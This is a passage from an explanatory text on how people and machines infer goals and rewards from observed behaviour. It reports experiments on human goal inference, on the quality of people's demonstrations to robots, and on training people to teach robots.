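*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. People saw an agent act on an arrangement of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it was trying to achieve. In other trials, they saw the start and finish and judged which first action the agent had taken. GenEA, a model of the observer's reasoning about the agent's plans, correlated with people's judgements at 0.88, significantly better than the alternatives, which included a planner from robotics and a set of simple heuristics.

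Average ratings of this sort do not by themselves show that individuals hold graded beliefs. If each person eliminates one of two goals, leaving 70% certain of the first and 30% certain of the second, the average is the same as if everyone were 70% sure of the first.

People also infer more than the reward. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), people read stories about someone eating a particular food. They inferred that the person wanted it more if getting it took more effort. When the story did not mention the effort, they inferred that it had been small. These judgements changed when people were told how close the characters were, and only a model that included the relationship reproduced the change. An observer that considered only food and effort would have the wrong features for these stories, and under the exact rule could eliminate the true explanation.

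### People as demonstrators

When a machine is the observer, the quality of the inference depends on the demonstrations people provide. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to teach a simulated robot one of four navigation tasks. Participants clicked on a starting point and the program drew the best route from it, so they could not make mistakes in the route. They only had to choose the most informative starting points, and the best teacher would win $4.

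Half the participants received general advice to choose paths where the robot had several good options, because a path provides little information if the alternatives are obviously bad. The table shows how many people in each group of ten chose an optimal set, and the average share of possible reward weights that their demonstrations did not eliminate.

| Task | Optimal teachers, no advice | Optimal teachers, advice | Weights left, no advice | Weights left, advice | Weights left, best possible |
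|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two equally costly terrains | 3 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2. One terrain more costly | 0 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| 3. Two equal goals | 2 | 6 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 4. Two unequal goals | 0 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Five of the 40 people without advice taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 who received it. Advice reduced the remaining uncertainty in every task, but the reduction was statistically significant only in Task 2. In the paper's text, Task 3 is the significant one, which contradicts the paper's table. Even with advice, most people were far from optimal. Some assumed that the longest path must be the most informative, and others started too close to the goal.

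These results are a problem for learners such as BIO-IRL, which assume that the teacher has chosen a good demonstration, because most people would not have thought of the better one.

People nevertheless change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from them. Ho and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 people each, in which some participants did a task and others tried to show it to a partner. The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2016, and the version posted online in October 2026 reports the same study rather than a replication.

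The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals. When several routes led to the correct goal, people demonstrating the task preferred one that ruled out the other goals early. For the two goals where the choice of route could do this, they took such a route in an average of 1.82 of three attempts, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

In the second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and stepping on others lost points, and a learner would have to work out which were which. People who were only doing the task went straight to the goal. People who were demonstrating the task wandered across different safe colours and often looped back over them. They revisited a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people only doing the task. The demonstrators won just as many points, because there was no penalty for extra steps.

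An exact observer could learn from these winding routes if it correctly assumed that steps carried no penalty, because a loop over orange tiles would then be optimal only if orange were safe. But if it assumed even a tiny penalty for each step, the loop would be suboptimal whichever tiles were safe, and the observer would eliminate every candidate and learn nothing from the person's attempt to help. A noisily rational observer with the same false assumption would treat the loop as somewhat unlikely and could still learn from it.

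Training can improve human demonstrators more than written advice did. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), 20 novices demonstrated tasks to a robot that copies behaviour instead of inferring a reward. Some first practised with augmented-reality guidance, based on which demonstrations had led to successful robots. After the guidance was removed, the average success rate at moving blocks was 63 percentage points higher for robots taught by the trained group.

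Two months later, without further practice, the trained group still led on new tasks, by 24 points for avoiding obstacles and 39 points for handling unfamiliar fruit. In the study's simulations, every demonstration completed the task, but differences in path, timing and angle of contact reduced the robot's success by 70 points on average. The robot does not eliminate reward functions, so the results do not show that the same training would help an exact observer.
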